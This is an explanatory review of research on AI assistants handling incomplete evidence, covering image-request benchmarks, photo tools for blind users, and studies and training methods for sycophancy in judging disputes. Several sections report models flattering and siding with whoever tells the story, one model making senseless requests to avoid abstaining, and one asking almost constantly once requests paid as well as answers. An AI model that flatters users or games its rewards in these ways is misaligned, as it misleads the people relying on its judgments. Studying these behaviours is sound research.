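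The 22 models identified the object in 79.8% of cases when they started with a clear image, but in about 17.5% when they had to ask for one. For objects behind blocks, the figures were 98.3% and 8.2%. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the test, averaged 24.8% and made 0.2 requests per question. Most of that score came from the cropped photographs, where it was right 93.6% of the time without asking for anything. De Min and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models had seen these photographs in training, but they couldn't check. On the other six datasets, GPT-5.2 averaged 13.3%.

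Larger models weren't reliably better. InternVL3-1B scored 27.1% and the 8-billion-parameter version 12.7%, apparently because the smaller model made requests where the larger one answered "I do not know." To test whether models understood the requests they made, the researchers replaced the useful options with senseless ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, one of the models that made the most requests, chose the senseless ones more often than the sensible ones (49% compared with 37%). It seems to have made requests to avoid answering "I do not know" rather than to get a better image.

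Three models that usually abstained, including the larger InternVL3, made 60–90% fewer requests when the requests made no sense. They apparently had some idea of what would help but rarely asked for it.

Giving models a hint, such as that moving the object in front might reveal what was behind it, raised average accuracy by 8.3 points, but only to 25.8%, about what they would get by picking one of the four answers at random. In 16% of cases, the model kept making requests until it ran out of turns. When models had to write their own replies instead of choosing an option, the best open-weight model gave a correct answer or a useful request only 11.7% of the time.

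### What happened when requests earned a reward

De Min and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two small models on only sketches and cropped photographs. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned 0. A valid request earned 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on the version.

These numbers determine how sure a model should be before it answers. If a request scores 0.5, answering has a higher expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. At 0.75, it has to be more than 75% sure. At 1, an answer can never score higher than a request, so the model has no reason to risk answering.

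| Model | Reward for a request | Average accuracy | Requests per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | Untrained | 4.5% | 0.3 |
| | 0.5 | 40.4% | 1.1 |
| | 0.75 | 39.4% | 1.1 |
| | 1 | 40.7% | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Untrained | 11.0% | 0.4 |
| | 0.5 | 37.4% | 0.9 |
| | 0.75 | 38.6% | 1.2 |
| | 1 | 17.2% | 15.1 |

When trained with the smaller rewards, both models had a higher average than any untrained model in the study. They also improved on all five kinds of image they hadn't trained on, though the best untrained models still did better on some of these. Their scores remained far below the 75% and 81% they reached when given clear images from the start.

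With equal rewards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B asked almost constantly, averaging 60 requests per question about people hidden in videos. It scored 91.3% on cropped photographs, one of the two kinds it had trained on, which raised its overall average to 17.2%. On the other six datasets it averaged 4.9%, down from 11.8% before training. On ChangeIt, its accuracy fell to 6.8% (the paper's text says 5.4%), compared with 55.6% when a request earned 0.75.

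LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B had its best average with equal rewards, although it made more than three times as many requests as it did with the smaller rewards. Equal rewards are therefore risky, but they don't always cause a collapse.

In all of these tests, the simulated user carried out every valid request immediately and without complaint. Real users may not know how to do what the assistant asks.

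### Blind and low-vision users

People who are blind or have low vision rely on AI assistants to read packages and labels, and they often can't see what is wrong with a photograph. For *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States. About two-thirds would mostly use AI alone to read a food label, and 45% would do so for a medication label, even though several tools warn against it. More than half rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person.

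The researchers then tested four models on 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken of household products, using only photographs that sighted people could still make out. The best model identified 98% of products in good photographs but only 75% in those with blur, bad framing, rotation or another flaw. GPT-4.1, the best of the four on flawed images, was right 69% of the time when a photograph had several flaws. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

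Some errors were dangerous. One person said that a tool had identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is very allergic. But the most frequent complaint was about accurate descriptions that left out something critical, such as "beans" without the kind of beans. It would help if the tool said what it couldn't read, as in "This is canned fruit, but glare covers the name of the fruit." The user would then know that tilting the can might reveal the name.

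Taking another photograph is extra work for the user. Nearly half of the respondents said it took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and most needed two or three photographs. Suppose retakes fix 60 of every 100 flawed photographs and raise accuracy on those from 75% to 98%. Errors then fall from 25 to about 11 (60 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.25), so about seven people have to take another photograph for each error avoided. The extra work is clearly worthwhile for someone with a food allergy, but perhaps not for someone tidying a cupboard. An assistant that knows why the user is asking can therefore judge when to request a retake better than one that always does.

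Some deployed tools already make such requests. Be My AI, which describes images for blind users, may suggest that they take a new picture, contact a volunteer or ask it whether the photograph is in focus. Of the 47 people who commented on this, 26 were positive and 21 had mixed or negative experiences, often because the tool didn't explain how to fix the problem. Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph wasn't good enough.

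In 2024, Liu and others tested whether models could tell visually impaired people which way to move the camera. De Min and colleagues note that this test covered one kind of problem and a single conversational turn, and didn't measure whether following the advice led to a better answer. Microsoft's Seeing AI beeps to help users bring a product or barcode into view. Of the 41 people who commented on the beeps, 27 had mixed or negative experiences. Some found it hard to make small adjustments while holding the phone steady, and others said the feedback could be misleading. Several wanted more detailed guidance while they were still aiming the camera, which an assistant that sees only the finished photograph can't give.

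### What no photograph can settle

Every question in *ProactiveBench* has an image that should settle it, so a model could get a perfect score just by asking for the right pictures. Photographs alone can't settle many real questions. A sharp photograph of a mole shows its colour and outline, but not whether it has changed since last year, or whether it itches or bleeds. The user can answer those questions, so the assistant should ask them instead of requesting a closer shot. With a lump under the skin, the user can say whether it hurts but may not know how to judge how it feels to the touch, so someone with medical training has to examine it.

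Wild mushrooms are harder still to identify from photographs, because identification may depend on the smell, the spore colour or the base of the stem, which the forager may have left in the ground. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious poisoning is 1,000 times as bad as a good meal is good. Eating the mushroom then makes sense only if the chance of poisoning is below about 1 in 1,000, so being 99% sure of the species is not nearly enough. The assistant can ask about the smell, but the answer is also evidence selected by the user, and a forager who hopes to eat the mushroom may smell what they expect to smell. The assistant can name the likely species and its poisonous lookalikes, but it should also say that photographs can't show whether the mushroom is safe and that the user shouldn't eat it unless an expert has identified it in person.

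## Whether verdicts on disputes follow the person telling the story

When a user asks an assistant to judge a quarrel, they are describing someone else's behaviour and have a stake in the verdict. Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, fall out over the washing-up, and each asks the same assistant, in separate conversations, who is in the wrong. It tells Ana that Ben is lazy and tells Ben that Ana is controlling.

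The assistant may be missing facts. Perhaps Ana didn't mention that she had shouted, and Ben didn't mention that the pans had sat in the sink for three days. Even a fair judge would lean different ways after hearing such different stories. Or the assistant may show *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or praising users more than the evidence warrants. It would then side with whoever is asking, even if it had both stories.

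Some invented figures show how to tell these causes apart.

| What the assistant reads | Who is asking | Chance that it sides with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's account | Ana | 85% |
| Ben's account | Ben | 25% |
| Both accounts | Ana | 65% |
| Both accounts | Ben | 45% |
| Both accounts, with letters instead of names | Not stated | 55% |

When the assistant has only the asker's account, its verdict swings by 60 points depending on which flatmate asks. When it has both accounts, the verdict still swings by 20 points, which must be favouritism because the facts are the same whoever asks. If favouritism is equally strong when the assistant has only one account, the other 40 points come from missing facts. Hiding who is asking would remove the favouritism, but the assistant would still need the other flatmate's account to fill in the missing facts.

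### How often models excuse the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They measured this as the share of endorsements among replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what a user had done or planned.

The models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39% on general requests for advice. It was 51% on Reddit posts whose authors other people had blamed, and 47% on statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature. The headline 49% seems to be the average of these three gaps, so it probably means percentage points. Most replies took no clear position, and the rates exclude them. Of a typical model's replies to the 3,027 general requests, only 885 counted.

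The Reddit posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues treated the verdict in the top comment as the standard. They chose 2,000 posts where that verdict went against the poster, then told the models to answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", using the forum's abbreviations. The models answered "not at fault" about half the time.

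The commenters and the models read the same posts, so missing facts can't explain why the models were more lenient. But the Reddit verdicts are an imperfect standard, because the commenters had also heard only one side and may have been wrong about the quarrel. The verdicts also reflect the norms of one online community, although Cheng and colleagues say their results held up when they used judgments from paid online workers instead.

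The sample also included only posters whom commenters had judged to be in the wrong, so a model could disagree with the commenters only by excusing the poster. A model that disagreed at random on one post in five would seem to excuse 20% of wrongdoers, even if it was just as likely to blame the innocent. The posters had also been frank enough for strangers to blame them, so the sample may exclude people who left out their worst behaviour.

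The models in this study, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are also no longer current. Anthropic's study of Claude, using a different measure, found sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations.

### What agreement does to the person asking

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit disputes in which commenters had sided against the poster. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the commenters. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

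Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table compares people whose adviser agreed with them with people whose adviser didn't.

| Experiment | People | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
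| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, these differences were about 1 point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Of the participants whose adviser had disagreed with them, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 50% of the others.

People trusted the agreeing model 6–9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. A warm tone made no difference to how right they felt. Participants were about as likely to call the agreeing model objective or fair as the disagreeing one, so users may not notice when an assistant is favouring them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim,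 2026) reports that most people given a choice of response styles preferred sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

These experiments compared a model that approved with one that condemned, with no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the condemnation. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some people may have been right to become more confident. The results therefore show that an assistant's verdict can change what people intend to do about a conflict, but not how often it changes their minds for the worse.

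### Putting both sides to the same model

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark in *Social Sycophancy*. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. One of the benchmark's tests asks about the same conflict from each side, which avoids relying on posters who were judged to be in the wrong.

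The both-sides test takes Reddit posts where commenters had judged the poster not at fault, and adds a version of each story told by the other person. A model fails if it tells both narrators that they aren't at fault. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that the ELEPHANT researchers found models did this in nearly half of cases.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the test on newer models with 1,000 pairs of posts, using both consumer apps and developer interfaces. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82% of pairs through the developer interface but only 43% in the app. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both more often in the app, by 24 percentage points. Most studies test only the developer interface, so they may misjudge what the public sees. Wang, in *Measuring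 Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, reports less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before answering.

A model can clear both narrators without favouring whoever tells the story. Sometimes neither person in a quarrel is at fault, and the forum has a verdict for that, but models can't choose it in the test. The two versions can also differ in content. In one version of a dispute, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks about going out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A model might excuse her because that version says she needed the night off, rather than because she is the one asking.

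A model can also clear both narrators by chance. If it cleared 70% of narrators at random, it would clear both in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and blame both in 9%. Reporting how often a model blames both narrators would help distinguish inconsistency from favouritism.

### Giving the model both accounts

To isolate favouritism, researchers have to keep the facts the same and change only who is asking. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, did this with 60 disputes about things like overhanging trees, inheritances and dirty dishes. For each dispute, they wrote two accounts from the same facts and always showed the model both.

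They labelled one account "my side" and the other "their side", then asked whether the model would side with "me" or "them". Swapping the labels and the order gave four versions of each dispute, or 240 prompts in all. They averaged over the two orders and calculated the bias towards the user:

Bias = [s(A) − s(B) when A is the user] − [s(A) − s(B) when B is the user]

Here s is the model's score for siding with a party, on a log-odds scale where each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A fair model would have a bias of 0. The average bias was 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. In an otherwise evenly balanced dispute, a bias of 9.3 would mean a 1% chance of siding with Ana when Ben is the user and a 99% chance when Ana is.

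Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favoured the other party in a minority of them. Both models had to answer in one word, so they couldn't say that both parties were partly right.

Telling the models to be fair worked poorly. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 under every instruction. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, its bias fell but did not disappear. When they told it not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.9.

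People can't forget which side of a dispute a friend is on, but software can send the dispute to a copy of a model that doesn't have that information. Christian and Mazor call this *self-blinding*.

1. The researchers replace "my side" and "their side" with random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side".
2. A fresh copy of the model reads this version, without the earlier conversation, and picks a side.
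3. The original model, which still knows who the user is, sees the copy's choice and gives its own verdict.

This reduced the bias far more than any instruction, but some remained because the original model could overrule the copy. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't. Qwen did so 94% and 89% of the time, respectively.

Christian and Mazor interpret this gap as knowing sycophancy. A simpler explanation is that the original model treats the copy's answer like any other input and combines it with its own bias toward the user. Either way, a developer could remove the remaining bias by reporting the copy's verdict directly.

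The developer would probably have to build the blinding into the software. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy, Qwen almost never did so in these disputes, and the models often gave the copy too little information. Both models are old, so the experiment is worth repeating on current ones.

### How the story and question are worded

Users rarely supply two complete accounts. When there is only one, software can still rewrite it in the third person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this and other changes on 2,939 Reddit posts, using four models from 2025 or earlier. Another model made the edits. Two reviewers checked 100 of them and found the core conflict intact in every one.

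| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the model's own inconsistency) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edit, such as adding a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Short edit meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Still in the first person, without the forum's style | 21.3% |
| Third person | 27.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva combine the last two rows into a rate of 24.3% and conclude that models treat narrative perspective as morally relevant. But the narrator is still "I" in the fourth row, so much of the effect may come from dropping the forum's language, including the question "AITA?" ("Am I the Asshole?"). Switching to the third person added only six points. These rewrites also tended to replace blame on one party with blame on both or neither, so they didn't simply correct a bias towards the narrator.

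Across all posts, models were slightly more likely to blame narrators after the researchers edited the posts so that the narrators defended themselves. In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, and he ended by asking whether he was wrong. When the researchers replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. A model can therefore favour the speaker without accepting all of the speaker's claims.

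The format of the question mattered even more. Models held the narrator solely at fault in 38.2% of cases when asked to choose a verdict from a fixed list and then explain it, but in 9.2% when given only the story, with no instructions. Neither figure is a normal rate of blame, because the researchers had balanced the sample to include many blameworthy narrators. Across formats, verdict changes that cleared a narrator outnumbered those that blamed one by 4.3 to 1.

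Most users just tell their story, so the lenient free-form format is closer to ordinary use. Tests that require a one-word verdict, as the Reddit and both-sides tests did, may therefore understate the leniency that users encounter. But not all of this drop is favouritism, because the models gave no verdict in 21% of the free-form replies, which may be the right response to one side of a quarrel. A separate model also had to classify the free-form replies, and two human annotators agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time.

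Models that reason at length before answering weren't clearly steadier. When the researchers tested four of them, 19.4% of verdicts changed.

### When agreeing with the user is reasonable

A user's account is evidence, so a fair judge who hears it should usually become somewhat more inclined to side with the user. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of people who were wronged in a quarrel say they were wronged, and 45% of people who were mostly at fault say the same. Hearing that claim doubles the odds that the user was wronged, so a judge who started at 50% should move to 67%.

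If Ana and Ben each tell such a story in separate conversations, a fair assistant talking to Ana should think it 67% likely that she was wronged, and when talking to Ben should think the same of him. These estimates are consistent because they are based on different evidence. The assistant makes a mistake if it flatly tells each of them "you did nothing wrong", or if it would have said 67% whatever the story contained.

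In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy. They asked models for probabilities about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether it was culturally acceptable. They then added an opinion, attributed either to a named third person or to the user ("I believe..."). If a model is only treating the opinion as evidence, its probabilities should shift by about the same amount in both cases. A larger shift when the opinion is the user's suggests sycophancy.

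The table applies the average shifts for three of their models to a starting probability of 50%.

| Model | After a third person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

About four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift towards the user's opinion would have happened no matter who held that opinion. A test that counted the whole shift as sycophancy would have overstated the problem for GPT-4o-mini, but not for Llama, which shifted only when the opinion was the user's.

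Atwell and colleagues also check whether a model's final probability fits its own earlier estimates, using Bayes' rule:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

X might be "this action was wrong" and E a new fact about it. Suppose a model starts with a 50% probability for X and estimates that E is 80% likely if the action was wrong and 40% likely if it wasn't. Those estimates imply a new probability of 67%. If the model moves to 80%, it has overreacted, and a user who pushes it higher makes the error worse. If it moves only to 55%, the same push may bring it closer to 67%. The researchers generally found this pattern, so sycophancy can make an answer more accurate by accident.

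This standard tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. A model that treated every narrator as honest could pass while accepting both Ana's account and Ben's. The comparison with a third person also fits quarrels poorly, because the user was there, so their account of what happened deserves more weight than a stranger's guess.

That defence doesn't work for Christian and Mazor's disputes, because the model had accounts from both people who were there. If GPT-4.1's average bias were treated as a belief, it would mean that being the user multiplies a person's odds of being right by about 107. Users may be slightly more or less likely to be right, but nothing could justify a factor that large.

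### What blinding can fix

Blinding is most useful when the user supplies both people's words, such as a complete exchange of messages. Software could replace the names with letters, ask a fresh copy of the model who behaved worse, and base the verdict on its answer. The software would also have to remove the user's commentary, because a line such as "look what I have to put up with" shows who is asking.

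If the user pastes only three hostile messages, blinding helps much less. The copy would see those messages from Person D and nothing from Person Q, and would probably blame D. It couldn't tell what Q wrote in between, or whether the user picked the worst three of 40.

Asking the user to describe the partner's side may remind them of something they left out, but the answer is still the user's version. Christian and Mazor's two accounts came from the same list of facts, and few people could write their opponent's case so fairly during a quarrel. Only evidence that the user didn't choose or write, such as the partner's own account or the rest of the correspondence, can supply the missing facts. An assistant that obtains this evidence should still use blinding, because the models in the experiment favoured the user even when given both accounts.

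Blinding should apply only to the question of who was at fault. To give safety advice, the assistant has to know which person it is talking to, and it shouldn't wait for the partner's account. Ana and Ben are only arguing about dishes, so they could each type an account into the same conversation and let the software hide who wrote which.

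## Whether the behaviour can be trained without too many questions or caveats

Blinding changes only what a model sees. Developers can also train the model itself to respond better to one-sided or incomplete evidence. This is hard because the model must learn to ask about missing facts without questioning every user, and to state important limits without hedging every answer.

### Why ordinary training favours guessing

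Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores, which may come from people who compare replies or from a program that checks answers. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) points out that in most training, the model is still expected to give a single reply to a fixed question.

Suppose a user asks for a company's tax losses without naming a year, and the accounts cover two. A guess is right half the time, so it scores 0.5 on average. A clarifying question scores nothing, because the scoring ends before the user can reply. A lucky guess also scores as much as an informed answer. Human raters who see only one reply may also favour guesses, since a full answer looks more helpful than a question.

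Letting the conversation continue during training isn't enough to teach a model to ask clarifying questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a small model with a simulated user who could reply. When they rewarded only the final answer, the model asked for clarification on 9% of ambiguous questions. In tests before this stage it had never asked for clarification on them, so training probably had few good clarifying questions to reinforce.

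The choice of practice questions can make this behaviour harder to train. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters trained a model for legal and other professional work. The company generated many practice questions from documents and kept only those that contained every fact needed for an answer. That makes the answers easier to grade, but such questions give a model no practice at noticing gaps.

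### How Anthropic trained Claude on one-sided accounts

Anthropic started by measuring the problem in real use. It sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. An automated classifier found that in about 38,000 of these (6%), people were asking what they should do in their own lives. Just over three-quarters of those 38,000 concerned health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) or money (11%).

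Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships came up much more often than spirituality, so they accounted for about a third of sycophantic conversations. In some, Claude agreed outright that the other person was wrong. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

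Anthropic found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, versus an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If those rates held in every domain, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point (0.06 × 9) to the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations. Unless pushback is much more effective in those conversations, most of the gap between 9% and their 25% rate must have another cause. Anthropic's other suggestion, that Claude hears only one side, is a good candidate.

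The training had four steps.

1. The researchers identified the kinds of pushback that led to sycophancy, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail.
2. They used these patterns to build synthetic scenarios in which someone asks for advice about a relationship.
3. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded how well each response followed Claude's constitution.

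Anthropic doesn't describe the next step, but in training of this kind the model normally learns to favour the response with the better grade.

To test the result, the researchers took conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. They gave the new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself. Models tend to stay consistent within a conversation, so this made it harder for the new model to stop being sycophantic.

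When giving relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The rate also fell across the other kinds of guidance, although the synthetic scenarios were only about relationships. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another, a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to estimate their intelligence from their writing, and it declined because it had too little information.

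Anthropic cautions that many things change between generations of a model and that it had no version trained without the new scenarios to compare, so it can't say how much of the improvement the scenarios caused. The published rates also measure only sycophancy. They don't show whether the new models became less willing to support users who were right, as some models did when researchers told them to change an answer only in response to evidence that held up when rechecked.

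A large advantage of this method for quarrels is that it doesn't need a known right answer. The grader only has to judge whether a response handled a one-sided account well. But the grader was another copy of Claude, so if both favour the person giving the account, training may not correct that bias.

### Rewarding questions that match a checklist

When a problem has a right answer, researchers can reward the assistant's questions directly. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, AskBench, starts from exam questions with known answers. In one, the test-taker must give the most likely diagnosis for a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, given his heart tracing. A language model rewrites the exam question to mention only a patient with chest pain and a tracing, and lists the details it removed, such as the patient's age, his medical history and the sudden onset.

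The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on incomplete questions like this. A larger model played the user, revealed only what the small model asked for, and gave these rewards.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers when it should still be gathering facts | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the list | 0.8 |
| Asks about the whole list | 1 |
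| Ends with the right answer | 1 |
| Ends with a wrong answer | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

The model now loses 2 points for guessing early, even if it guesses right. After training, its accuracy on incomplete questions rose from 33% to 62%. It obtained everything on the list before answering in 68% of the conversations that ended in an answer, up from 21%. Once it had everything, it asked for more in only 3% of conversations.

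Zhao and colleagues trained another version on questions that contained confident false claims, such as a wrong account of how a drug works. It learned to correct them, but in 46% of test conversations with false claims, it asked at least one needless question after settling everything.

Both versions also started to question people who had left nothing out. On a separate set of vague and clear tasks, the untrained model answered all of the clear ones directly, but the version trained on missing facts did so for 62.5% and the version trained on false claims for 50%. These percentages would fit a test with only eight clear tasks, so they are rough. A drop was to be expected, though, because every training request had something missing or wrong, which gave the model no chance to learn that some requests are complete.

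Some of the other gains are hard to attribute to better questions. On complete medical exam questions, where the model had nothing to ask, accuracy rose from 65% to 94%, and the version trained on false claims reached 99%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model, scored 94%. The same judge supplied the training rewards and scored the conversations in AskBench, so the small model may have partly learned what that judge accepts. However, Zhao and colleagues found that other judges' decisions about final answers were fairly stable.

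### Rewarding replies that improve the answer

AskBench's rewards depend on having a checklist for every training question, which a language model generates. Li and colleagues do without checklists in a method called CIGAsk, which scores a question by how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the right answer with and without that reply:

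IG = log P(y* given the conversation with the reply) − log P(y* given the same conversation without it)

Here y* is the right answer, P is the frozen copy's probability for it, and IG is the information gain. The program limits IG to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3 to get the reward.

One of their examples is the question about tax losses, where the table has figures for 2018 and 2019 and the user means 2019. Suppose the frozen copy gives the right figure a probability of 0.4. If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the reply raises this to 0.9, IG is log(0.9 ÷ 0.4) = 0.81 and the reward is 0.24. If the model asks for "more context" and the user repeats the question, the probability stays at 0.4 and the reward is 0.

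The copy that scores the questions has to be frozen, because otherwise the scoring shifts as the model learns. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own clarifying questions, it asked them for only 23% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% when a frozen copy did the scoring.

Information gain can't teach a model when to keep quiet, so CIGAsk adds a bonus or penalty at the end of each conversation.

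| Question | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the model thinks a question has a probability p of being ambiguous. Asking then has an expected bonus of 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p), and not asking has −0.3p. Asking comes out ahead when p is above one in three. If silence on a clear question also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one in two, so the zero in the table makes the model quicker to ask. (The training method also rescales rewards, which may move these thresholds.)

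The researchers tested CIGAsk on questions about financial tables, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows what each part of the reward contributed.

| Reward for the final answer, plus | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |
| Information gain | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Bonus and penalty | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
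| Both | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

The bonus did the most to make the model ask clarifying questions, and information gain made those questions more useful. But only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of every 100, the full method would ask for clarification on roughly 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so about 60% of its requests would be needless. Gemma-2-9B trained with the same recipe asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous questions and 3% of clear ones, so only about one request in six would be needless. How much a trained model over-asks therefore depends heavily on the starting model.

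CIGAsk needs each question to have a known right answer and a label for whether it is ambiguous. It also assumes that the user replies truthfully. A misleading reply makes the right answer look less likely, so the model loses reward for asking a good question. Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a model with a weak simulated user that often misstated what it had meant. The model asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions.

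These tests also used ambiguous questions rather than the underspecified ones that Huang and colleagues study, so the missing information was easy to supply. A user who asks about tax losses knows which year they mean, but one who asks whether their partner is abusive may have to recall, and be willing to report, what happened the last time they said no.

### Patient and impatient users

An assistant that can ask only a limited number of questions should ask the most valuable ones. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to do this for people who want to generate an image. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a natural request. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own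 description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with two kinds of simulated user. The patient user answered every question. The impatient one could stop answering at any time, became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, and answered about two-thirds of the questions on average. In training, the assistant could ask exactly one question per hidden detail. The table shows how much the assistant recovered on new images under the same rule.

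| Assistant | Without asking | Patient user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15% | 28% | about 28% |
| Trained with patient users | 14% | 78% | 69% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18% | 76% | 66% |

The first column shows that training made little difference when the assistants couldn't ask questions, so they hadn't simply become better at guessing. Training with impatient users was meant to teach the assistant to put its best questions first, but it gave no advantage, even with impatient users.

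When the trained assistants could decide when to stop asking questions, they stopped too soon. With patient users, they asked an average of 1.9 fewer questions after patient training and 4.8 fewer after impatient training. Recovery fell in every setting, by 7 to 13 percentage points. This drop was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, so the cause was probably too few questions rather than worse ones. This is unsurprising, since the training fixed the number of questions and never rewarded a decision to stop or continue.

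Pranav and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people. Each saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image that matched it, and answered up to 15 questions from either the untrained assistant or the one trained with patient users. The assistant kept asking until the participant chose to stop.

| Average per image | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
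| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant improved the images almost twice as much with fewer questions, although the similarity gains were small in absolute terms (identical images would score 1). Its questions were about 21 words longer and people wrote longer answers, so counting questions misses some of the effort it required. The study is good evidence that an assistant can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions. It can't show whether the assistant would stop at the right time, because the participants decided when to stop.

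### Training on users who say less

If real users leave things out, it seems sensible to train with simulated users who do the same. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tried this with assistants that handle shop orders and travel bookings. Each sentence in the simulated user's replies had a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]". The simulated user didn't know which sentences were missing, but still had the information and could repeat it.

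Removing sentences from the replies hurt every model's performance. On the shop tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with complete replies succeeded 54% of the time when replies were complete and 41% when 40% of the sentences were missing. Training the same model with 40% of the sentences missing didn't make it better at handling gaps. It succeeded 39% of the time with incomplete replies and 47% with complete ones.

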